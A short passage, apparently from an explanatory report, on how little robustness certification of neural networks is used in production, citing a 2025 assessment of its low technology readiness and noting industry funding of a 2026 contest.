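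There is much less public evidence of robustness certificates being used in production. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certification research had remained at low levels of technology readiness. They also complained that researchers rarely compare the memory and computing time of different methods in a way that would help a company choose one. Companies do take an interest, however. The software firms SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for the computing time in the 2026 contest.
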